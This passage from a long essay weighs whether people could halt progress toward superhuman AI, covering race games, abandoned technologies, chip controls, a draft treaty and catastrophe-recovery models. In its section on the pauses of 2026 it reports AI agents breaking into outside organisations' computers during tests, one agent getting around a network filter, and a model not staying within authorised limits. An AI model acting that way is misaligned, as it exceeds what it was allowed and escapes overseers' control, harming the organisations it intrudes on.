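People also lead at conditional forecasting, which means estimating how one event would change the chances of another, such as how a particular party's victory would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute believe the systems are still behind the best superforecasters on these questions but expect them to improve gradually. The gap matters because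 most decisions depend on conditional forecasts.

Creative work is much harder to score. Originality was not the main problem in the research test, where one agent's paper received 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and 1 out of 4 for clarity. Novels and music can't be checked the way a proof can, and asking people which of two short passages they prefer is a poor test of a whole novel. Preferences can also mislead, since false claims worked as well as true ones in the persuasion experiments. Vinge's sentence requires machines to surpass people in every creative dimension, and readers may need decades to settle whether a machine has written a better novel than the best novelist.

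People's lead is probably largest in physical work. The recent achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are all work that a system can do on a computer. A plumber in an old house has to find the leak, reach behind a cupboard and feel whether a corroded joint will turn or snap. Robots have to practise such work largely in real time, so progress in mathematics or programming is a poor guide to how soon they will master it. But once one robot has learned the job, its owners can copy the skill to every other robot of the same design.

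## Whether people could choose to stop

Even if machines could surpass people at everything, their builders might choose not to let them. The claim that only a physical catastrophe could stop them starts from the premise that such restraint always fails in the end.

### The competition argument

In 1993 Vinge argued that a real law forbidding "a machine in the form of the mind of man", like those in some stories, would fail. He thought every advance in automation brings an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. In his interview with Reason, he found it more plausible that governments would pervert the Singularity than block it.

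Vinge's argument against bans depends on how much the winner gains. In his 2012 talk, he doubted that the first superhuman intelligence would wipe out its competitors, although first movers in biology have done "terrible things" to theirs. He thought that first intelligence might well consist of people working together over the Internet, and he expected several very different kinds of mind to exist side by side. If a country can survive coming second, it gives up less by holding back, and the argument is weaker.

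The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk from 2016, argued from three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible.

Davey (2016) summarised the talk in *Sam Harris TED Talk* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, and wrote that anyone who accepts these assumptions has to recognise that superintelligent AI is inevitable. The conclusion more or less follows, but only because the second assumption already includes the disputed claim that people will not stop. Someone who thinks they might stop will reject that assumption.

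Harris defended the second assumption by arguing that intelligence is valuable. People want to cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease and to understand their economies, so they will keep going if they can, and "there's no brake to pull". When he asked what could stop progress, his serious suggestions were a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic and an asteroid impact. He didn't include a decision to stop, apparently because he couldn't imagine one lasting "generation after generation". He is right that it would have to last that long. But people may not pursue a valuable technology if they also fear it, and Harris was giving his talk to make people afraid. He even proposed a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race, which would be pointless if nobody could influence how countries compete.

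In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that even if people neglect or forbid one line of research, better instruments and deeper understanding in other fields will keep making it easier, until "even a tiny effort" would complete it.

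Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. People might also never develop a technology that they could develop, even though the rest of science continued. Permanent restraint would be an example of this second case, so the conjecture implies that it won't happen but doesn't prove that it can't.

The conjecture is also weaker than the claim that only a catastrophe could stop machines from surpassing humans, in two ways. First, development efforts could cease without a catastrophe, for example if every government lost interest in paying for research. Second, the conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. If enhanced people could do everything that a superhuman machine could, the conjecture might be true even if nobody ever built the machine.

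Still, falling costs are the best reason to expect a ban to fail eventually. A project that requires a superpower's resources today may require only a company's in twenty years and a few hobbyists' in fifty. Monitoring may get cheaper too, but enforcers would have to catch every forbidden project, because a single success would defeat the ban.

### A game between two rivals

A simple game shows when competition prevents restraint. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build a superhuman machine. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

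| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by stopping. A does better by building in either case. The same is true of B, so both build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge described.

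Now suppose the rivals agree to stop, and inspectors catch a secret builder with probability $d$. Being caught costs the builder $p$. A lone builder can then expect $4 - dp$, and stopping is better if

$$4 - dp < 3, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad dp > 1$$

If inspectors catch one secret project in five, the penalty has to be greater than 5. If they catch half, a penalty a little above 2 is enough. A treaty can therefore work even if some cheating goes unnoticed. But the penalty has to come in time. If a secret builder finishes first and the machine makes its owner too powerful to punish, $p$ is zero no matter how good the inspectors are.

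The machine may also endanger its maker. Suppose that this lowers the value of building alone from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other numbers unchanged. If B stops, A now does better by stopping as well, without any penalty. If B builds, A still does better by building. So both stopping and both building are stable, and the result depends on trust. Let $q$ be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will stop. A should stop if

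$$3q + 1(1-q) > 2.5q + 2(1-q)$$

which works out to $q > 2/3$. A does not need to be certain of B, but needs to be fairly confident.

Trusting rivals to stop is harder when there are more of them. If each of ten rivals has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all ten stop is only about 60 per cent. If a single builder can spoil the agreement, that chance is too low to justify trusting them under the same payoffs.

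In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used similar games to argue that the AI race may not be an arms race. In her version, a player who builds loses one unit, and a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. But building by either player may also destroy everyone, in which case each player loses ten. She found that when the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other.

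Her numbers also show how the result changes with that chance, $x$. If the other player stops, a builder can expect $9 - 20x$, compared with 0 for stopping. If the other player builds, building brings $-1 - 10x$ and stopping brings $-10$. So:

- If $x$ is below 45 per cent, building is always better.
- If $x$ is between 45 and 90 per cent, each player does best by copying the other.
- If $x$ is above 90 per cent, stopping is always better.

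Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, so these percentages are not estimates. But they reveal a gap in Vinge's claim that work would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the result. His claim makes sense if each government mainly fears a rival's machine. But a government that expects its own machine to destroy it has no reason to build one, whatever its rivals do. The choice also depends on what the builders believe, so a government that wrongly thought its machine was safe would go ahead.

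When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent one, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power would produce one first.

Chalmers took restraint more seriously than Vinge did. He divided defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of resources, and motivational ones, in which people don't want to build the machines or some people use laws, money or military force to prevent others from building them. He judged motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any, and he doubted that active prevention would work indefinitely. He also suggested that machines more intelligent than people might decide not to create successors, but that could happen only after machines had surpassed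 people.

### Technologies people have given up

Grace argues that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped, and her examples include strep A vaccines and penicillin. Strep A is a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, yet American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, so Grace concludes that the pressure to develop a valuable technology can be weaker than people assume.

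The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected many more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

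These examples show that competition does not force everyone to pursue every advantage. They are weaker evidence against the claim that only a physical catastrophe could stop machines from surpassing humans, because that could happen even if only some developers went ahead. Most states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but others built them. Four cases of restraint are worth comparing with AI in more detail.

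Scientists could try editing human embryos to change genes that a child would pass on to later generations, but hardly any have. Grace points out that countries held back without any explicit agreement, even though genetic improvements could make them more competitive. The known exception is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison. The restraint has held well, but the temptation is still small because thousands of genes affect intelligence, most of them only slightly. An edited child also takes about twenty years to grow up, whereas an AI company can start selling a new model soon after training it.

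**Biological weapons.** The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans their development and production, and most countries have joined. It has no inspectorate, so in the game $d$ was close to zero. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Even so, no state has fought a major war with these weapons since the treaty took effect, probably partly because they are not very useful: they act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. States have also kept a ban on lasers designed to blind people, but they failed to keep limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, which offered much larger advantages. Advanced AI also seems to offer large advantages, and it is even harder to limit because most of its uses are civilian.

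AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries that turned away from nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It attributes their decisions partly to accidents and partly to local protests that grew into national movements. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. France and China kept building reactors, but this did little to undermine Germany's decision, because a country can get electricity in other ways and its neighbours' power stations don't threaten it militarily. A country that gave up AI might feel less safe if others kept developing it.

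**Supersonic airliners.** The US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. The British and French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, and nothing replaced it. The ban was only part of the reason, since Concorde also used a lot of fuel to save a few hours for passengers who could afford it. Progress reversed without any catastrophe, but the knowledge of how to build such aircraft survived. In early 2025 an American company, Boom, flew a small supersonic test aircraft, and a few months later President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so the stop began to look temporary after half a century. AI is in a better commercial position than Concorde was, because the cost of a given AI task keeps falling.

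AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases of technologies that people gave up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI is easier to give up in one respect, because if a superhuman machine endangers its maker, the maker also has a selfish reason to stop.

In other respects AI is harder to restrain. Maas lists three features that seem to have helped in the past: a long development path with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. The first two are missing, because AI companies sell each model on the way to the next one, and several companies and countries compete. Public aversion may be growing. The Future of Life Institute, which favours regulation, reported in 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong rules on AI development, though people often support rules on a product while continuing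 to use it.

History books probably make restraint look rarer than it was. Maas points out that weapons people only planned get much less attention than those they built. When a state gives up a promising technology, later writers also tend to assume that it would never have worked. But people probably also mistake some temporary pauses for permanent ones. One of Maas's longest cases is a ban on firearms in Japan that lasted about 250 years, although historians dispute how strict it was. It ended in the nineteenth century, when Japan had to deal with foreign warships.

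Vinge's "someone else" would also have to be one of a few countries. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread. Copying a technology is far easier than inventing it, because the designs and skills already exist and everyone can see the benefits. Inventing it takes money, educated people, the rule of law and a culture that encourages new ideas, and few countries have all of these. If the leading countries banned a kind of AI before anyone had built it, the others might take a long time to develop it themselves. The argument fails if China or another capable country refuses to join the ban.

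### Chips as a point of control

AI developers need very large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. A few governments acting together could therefore cut off almost the entire supply of new chips, though no government can stop people from using the mathematics behind AI.

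Governments already use this power, though not to stop AI everywhere. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines. Some restricted chips still reach China, and American prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips. China is also developing its own chips and chip-making machines, and a ban aimed only at China gives it a strong reason to do so. It might be less eager if the ban applied to everyone.

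Large data centres are also hard to hide. The largest use as much electricity as a small city. Someone can copy a stolen program in minutes, but running it at that scale takes buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can see.

### A draft treaty

MIRI, the AI-risk institute, published a detailed plan in 2025 for controlling AI through chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Its main provisions are:

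- **Training.** Members ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ are legal, but inspectors monitor them. A lower ceiling applies to further training of an existing model.
- **Chips.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, has to keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Members also track the production and sale of new chips.
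- **Research.** Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on much cheaper training methods.
- **Enforcement.** Members share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. They can respond to violations with measures that range from sanctions to disabling the hardware.

People could keep using existing AI systems that count as safe under the agreement. In the game, the inspections raise $d$ and the enforcement measures raise $p$.

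An H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach it in a month, using only a megawatt or two of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 of the newer B200s would take three and a half hours. So inspectors could easily find a secret project as large as today's largest, but they would also have to find projects a hundred times smaller.

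The main technical objection is that training a machine to a given level of ability takes less and less computation. Suppose a machine able to surpass people would take $10^{27}$ operations to train with today's methods. If better algorithms cut that number to a third each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would fall below the treaty's ceiling in a little over six years. Members could lower the ceiling, but each tenfold reduction would gain them only about two years, and the limits would eventually apply to ordinary office computers.

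The ban on research is meant to prevent this. If it slowed the improvement in algorithms to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same machine would take 17 years to fall below the ceiling. Some slowing is likely, because researchers often need large experiments to find out whether an idea works. But a ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on data centres, because satellites can't detect a few people working at a whiteboard.

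The brain gives some idea of how far the computation needed for training might fall. At Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second, a brain performs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in its first twenty years, which is below the treaty's ceiling. The comparison leaves out everything the brain inherits from evolution, so it does not show that anyone could train a human-level AI with so little computation. It does suggest that no physical law keeps the computation required above a limit that inspectors could enforce.

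Scher and colleagues admit that new methods could make the agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They designed it to gain time, so even if it fully succeeded, it would not be a permanent stop. If researchers learned to make superintelligence safe, members would be free to build it.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 the leading AI companies slowed some of their own work. The immediate cause was a series of accidents. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The main pauses up to early October were these:

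| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trial-and-error training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of the same kind | Until 28 August, when it went ahead |
| Anthropic | Riskier environments for trial-and-error training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | From late September, with no fixed end |
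| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely |

OpenAI describes its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked OpenAI's September pause to incidents over the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a more recent trigger, an agent that got around a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised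 limits in internal tests.

These pauses count against the simplest version of the competition argument, in which building is always the better choice. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work while its rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. The pauses fit the version of the game in which the machine endangers its maker, since a company whose agents attack other people's computers risks lawsuits, new laws and losing its customers.

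The summer pauses were also short. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by about 9 per cent in two weeks. OpenAI had stopped only part of its work, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after starting the training run it had held back. The pause in late September was broader, but OpenAI presented it as a way to continue more safely.

Some people in the industry wanted to go further. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, supported a petition called Pacing the Frontier, arguing that rapid change would strain fragile social institutions. It attributed the speed to market competition and companies' need to justify their valuations. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress within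 the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

The companies therefore promised inspection, which requires relatively little of them, and left the pace of development to an agreement that did not yet exist. Companies behave this way when each is willing to stop only if the others do. Anthropic had already made this condition explicit in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy follows Vinge's argument. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although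 Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Governments did not agree to stop. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. That is far from a treaty to stop, but such talks are one way for rivals to build the trust that the game requires.

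### Restraint or only delay

The pauses of 2026 show that companies can stop valuable work at short notice, which contradicts Harris's remark about the missing brake. But those who paused expected to continue, and nobody proposed giving up superhuman machines for good, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether every capable company and country could keep a ban for a century.

A ban that could collapse in any given year can still have a good chance of lasting forever, but only if the risk keeps falling. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing every year. It has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years. If the annual risk is instead 1 per cent for the first twenty years, half that for the next twenty, and so on, the ban has about a 67 per cent chance of lasting forever.

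So the premise that restraint always fails assumes that the risk of failure will not fall fast enough. Bostrom's reasoning about costs supports this, because people will be more tempted to build a forbidden machine as it gets easier to build. A ban could become more secure if people came to see building such a machine as unthinkable, or if inspectors improved faster than the methods of evading them. Slavery was once legal almost everywhere and is now legal nowhere, so what people will tolerate can change greatly. But illegal slavery still exists, and a ban on superhuman machines could fail after a single violation.

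## What a catastrophe would have to do to stop progress for good

A disaster, like a ban, could fail to stop superhuman machines if even one group escaped it, since those survivors might eventually rebuild the computers and finish the work. The third premise of the only-catastrophe claim is that some physical disaster could stop progress permanently, so "extreme" has to mean at least severe enough to do that.

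A disaster could merely delay progress, as when a factory burns down and its owner rebuilds it. It could make civilisation collapse and take centuries to recover, or it could stop progress permanently. If civilisation recovers, even after a thousand years, the collapse was still a delay. The size of a disaster does not determine which outcome follows, so a list of large disasters like Harris's does not show whether any of them would stop progress for good.

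### Vinge's war and recovery scenarios

Vinge thought the most likely threat was nuclear war under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the strategy in which each side keeps enough weapons to destroy the other even after a first strike. In his Edge essay *MADness* (2013), he ranked dangers by multiplying their likelihood by their destructiveness, and put MAD warfare first. He thought people had survived the twentieth century more by luck than by wisdom. Political tensions may build for years, but the automated systems that control the weapons have to act faster than anyone can think. He contrasted terrorist groups, which have few members, with MAD, under which hundreds of thousands of talented people in the richest countries work to make a war unsurvivable.

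In "A Return to MADness", a scenario from Vinge's 2007 talk, environmental stress drives countries back to nuclear confrontation, and the war takes one "bad afternoon". According to Brand's summary, the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge was less definite in his notes. He wrote that he was sceptical of the early claims about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, but that nobody knew what the largest possible nuclear exchange would do.

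Vinge found another scenario, "The Wheel of Time", much more plausible than a peaceful future. In it, disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation, and people recover each time. The most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who salvage lost tools and techniques. Vinge asked how far population and technology would fall in each cycle and how long a cycle would last. He answered that "we know almost nothing", except that the worst disaster could probably kill everyone.

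Vinge's scenarios assume that people have already failed to work out the software for AI, so they don't directly describe what a war would do to a successful AI industry. But if people rebuild an industrial economy after each collapse, as in the Wheel of Time, they get another chance to build superhuman machines. Each catastrophe would then delay those machines, and only one that ended the cycle of recovery would prevent them.

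Vinge was fairly hopeful about the first recovery. In a 2012 interview with Wired, he said ruined cities would be rich sources of metal. This partly answers the worry that earlier generations have used up the easy ores, since much of the metal from those ores is now in buildings, cars and cables, in purer form than in the ground.

### How many years a loss would cost

Suppose a disaster destroys most of the computers that developers use to train AI, but factories survive and growth soon resumes at its old rate. If the share of computing power that survives is $s$, computing power normally grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and $P$ years pass before growth resumes, the delay in years is

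$$D = P + \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g}$$

Losing 90 per cent of computing power would set the largest training runs back by about 1.7 years if their fourfold yearly growth resumed at once. Losing 99.9 per cent would set them back by about 5 years, and each further tenfold reduction would add another 1.7 years.

These delays are short because growth has been very fast. The table shows how long it would take to regain the old level at slower rates. A factor of 1.5 a year is the long-run improvement in computing power per dollar, the only source of growth if spending stayed flat. Two per cent a year is closer to the growth rate of a rich economy.

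| Computing power lost | Fourfold growth a year | 1.5-fold growth a year | 2 per cent growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 116 years |
| 99.9% | 5 years | 17 years | 349 years |
| 99.9999% | 10 years | 34 years | 698 years |

Losing all but a millionth of the world's AI computing power under fast growth would delay progress less than losing 90 per cent under slow growth. Every delay in the table is finite, because computing power eventually returns to its earlier level as long as some of it survives and growth continues at any steady rate. To stop progress permanently, a disaster would have to prevent growth from resuming or keep computing power below some ceiling forever.

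### Losing the chip factories

Chip factories might not survive a catastrophe, and the most advanced ones are in very few places. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, reported that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, and South Korea had the rest. Their report, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion.

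Production has spread a little since then. TSMC started building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. That took more than three years even with help from the company's Taiwanese engineers and suppliers, so replacing the factories without that help would probably take longer than the report's minimum.

A war or earthquake in Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips, but data centres elsewhere could keep using the ones they had. If developers got no new chips for five years, better algorithms alone would increase effective compute threefold a year, or 243-fold in total. It would otherwise have grown tenfold a year, or 100,000-fold. Developers would then be about 400 times behind, a gap that about 2.6 years of growth at the old rate would close. The delay would be longer if algorithms improved more slowly without new hardware, or if many chips wore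 out, but it would still be a matter of years.

A disaster that destroyed working chips everywhere would be worse. In "The Machines Stop", a scenario in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge called semiconductors a possible single point of failure for civilisation, because they are in nearly everything and many are so alike that whatever destroys one may destroy the rest. His example of a credible threat was the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground, which can burn out electronics over a huge area. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build equipment without semiconductors. He thought they wouldn't save many lives but "might save civilization".

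Vinge also considered a massive software failure, which would do no physical damage. He doubted that it could stop every computer as long as people used many different programs for the same purposes.

Any modern product is hard to rebuild without the industries around it. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, including smelting the ore and making plastic from oil. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports that his prototype worked for 30 seconds. Thwaites was one man, while a surviving country would have engineers and machine tools. But a chip factory depends on far more industries than a toaster does, and losing several of them at once could extend a delay from a few years to decades.

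### What each disaster destroys

Four disasters that people often mention would do quite different damage:

| | People | Knowledge | Power supply | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear war | Could kill billions, mostly through famine | Much would survive in countries that nobody bombed | Gone in the target countries | Gone there, and short of supplies elsewhere |
| Severe pandemic | Could kill the largest share | Written knowledge would survive, but many skills would die with the people who had them | Intact but short of staff | Intact but short of staff |
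| Solar storm | Few direct deaths, more if power stayed off | Intact | Off for hours or days, or for months where large transformers failed | Stopped until power returned |
| Loss of Taiwan's factories | Depends on the cause | Mostly intact, apart from some of the engineers' know-how | Intact elsewhere | Most advanced chips gone for years |

A solar storm makes currents flow through long power lines, so it threatens the grid much more than computer chips. In March 1989, one cut off power to about six million people in Quebec for around nine hours. A much stronger storm could ruin transformers that take a year or more to replace. That would be a disaster, but engineers would still know how to make transformers, and many places would still have power.

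Past pandemics have done little to stop technological progress. Vinge plotted technology against population over tens of thousands of years and remarked that even the Black Death, which killed something like a third to a half of Europeans, "makes barely a nick". But fourteenth-century technology did not depend on anything as intricate as chip production, so the comparison understates the damage a similar pandemic could do now.

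Of the four, only nuclear war could do severe damage in every column. But even a war that destroyed the United States, Europe, Russia and China would leave many people alive elsewhere, with schools, libraries and some industry. Whether progress stopped for good would depend on what they and their descendants could rebuild.

### Surviving and recovering

Few people have studied this in detail. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for it, and governments have little reason to plan for a world in which their own country no longer exists.

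Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who wrote a series of articles on collapse and recovery, considered three cases, using a world population of 8 billion:

- **Half of people die, with no damage to buildings or the climate.** She thought extinction within about a generation "exceedingly unlikely". Leftover food and goods would keep many survivors going for between one and ten years, and tens of millions would then live by farming, hunting and gathering.
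- **90 per cent die, with heavy damage and a nuclear winter.** Extinction was still very unlikely, because hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people could live on stored food, fishing and hardy crops until the climate recovered.
- **99.99 per cent die, leaving 800,000 people.** Extinction was fairly unlikely, but she was less sure. Survivors might avoid one another for fear of disease, for example, and end up in groups too small to last.

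She put the point at which extinction becomes more likely than survival somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. One reason for her optimism is that separate groups would mostly face separate dangers. If 8 million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died out would be

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003$$

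or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance would be 45 per cent, but she found it implausible that a group so large would almost certainly die.

The survivors' skills matter as well as their number. Although members of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied, they died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez takes this as evidence against the idea that anyone can go back to living off the land. But she also estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves.

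These estimates concern survival, which is much easier than recovery. A thousand people might be enough to repopulate the Earth but could not run a chip factory. The argument from separate groups can also apply to recovery, since only one group has to rebuild industry for the others to copy it. But some obstacles would affect every group. If there were a 20 per cent chance that nobody could industrialise without cheap coal, the chance that no group rebuilt industry would be at least 20 per cent, however many tried.

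### Fuel for a second industrial revolution

The most discussed of these shared obstacles is the scarcity of coal and oil, as people have already extracted much of what was easy to reach. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who also wrote a handbook for rebuilding civilisation, asked whether survivors could build an industrial society without these fuels. Long Now reports his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

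The main problem is reaching the high temperatures needed to smelt metal and make glass, concrete and artificial fertiliser. Most of that heat now comes from fossil fuels. Dartnell's best suggestion was to burn wood for heat and use renewable energy for electricity. Solar panels would be hard to replace because they are made in much the same way as computer chips. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* describes blast furnaces in Brazil that already turn ore into iron using charcoal from fast-growing eucalyptus. Scrap steel from Vinge's ruined cities would also help, since melting it takes much less energy than smelting ore.

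Dartnell thought this combination would work only for a fairly small population, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a hectare of eucalyptus yields 15 tonnes of dry wood a year, containing about 270 gigajoules, and each person uses 50 gigajoules a year, around two thirds of today's world average. A hundred million people would need plantations covering about half the area of Germany. Eight billion people would need plantations covering nearly as much land as all the world's cropland, in addition to the land needed to grow food. Wind and water power would reduce these areas, but wood could not replace coal for a large population.

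Progress could stop permanently if the largest population that energy from wood and rivers could support was too small to sustain a chip industry. Nobody knows how many people that industry needs. A hundred million people seems enough for most of the industries of 1950, but today's chip makers rely on specialised suppliers in dozens of countries.

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for leaving oil and gas in the ground partly so that a future civilisation could use them to rebuild, according to Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022). The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes him as treating nuclear war and climate change as severe setbacks that would not necessarily doom civilisation.

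Survivors would also need the knowledge to build steam turbines and engines. Books would help, but Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation points out that people lived among Roman aqueducts for centuries without a society able to maintain them. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, which suggests survivors would return to it. The Industrial Revolution began only once, but that is weak evidence that it was a fluke, because other countries could copy Britain before they had time to start one themselves.

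A slow recovery would also leave more time for something else to kill the survivors. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019, from how long our species has survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the longer record of the human genus, they estimated that it was probably below 1 in 870,000. If recovery took 10,000 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 870,000 would give about a 1 per cent chance of extinction before it was complete, and 1 in 14,000 would give about 51 per cent. Neither figure includes wars, and a population that had shrunk to a few thousand would be in more danger than either suggests.

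Vinge thought the best protection was self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth. With them, even a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would not stop progress for good. No such settlement exists, so for now a catastrophe limited to Earth could be extreme enough to do so.

### A stop without a disaster or a decision

Progress might also end without a catastrophe or anyone deciding to end it, so a physical catastrophe may not be the only thing that could stop it. One possibility is that the population shrinks. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones points out that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average, too few to replace the population. He compares an "Expanding Cosmos", in which population and living standards keep growing, with an "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population shrinks towards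 zero. According to Jones, even a government that chose the best possible policy could get trapped in the Empty Planet if it acted too late.

The reason is that fewer people means fewer researchers. Take the earlier model of research, where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and $\lambda$ how much extra effort helps. If technology starts at $A = 1$ and grows at a rate $g_0$, and the number of researchers falls at a rate $\eta$ each year, technology approaches a ceiling:

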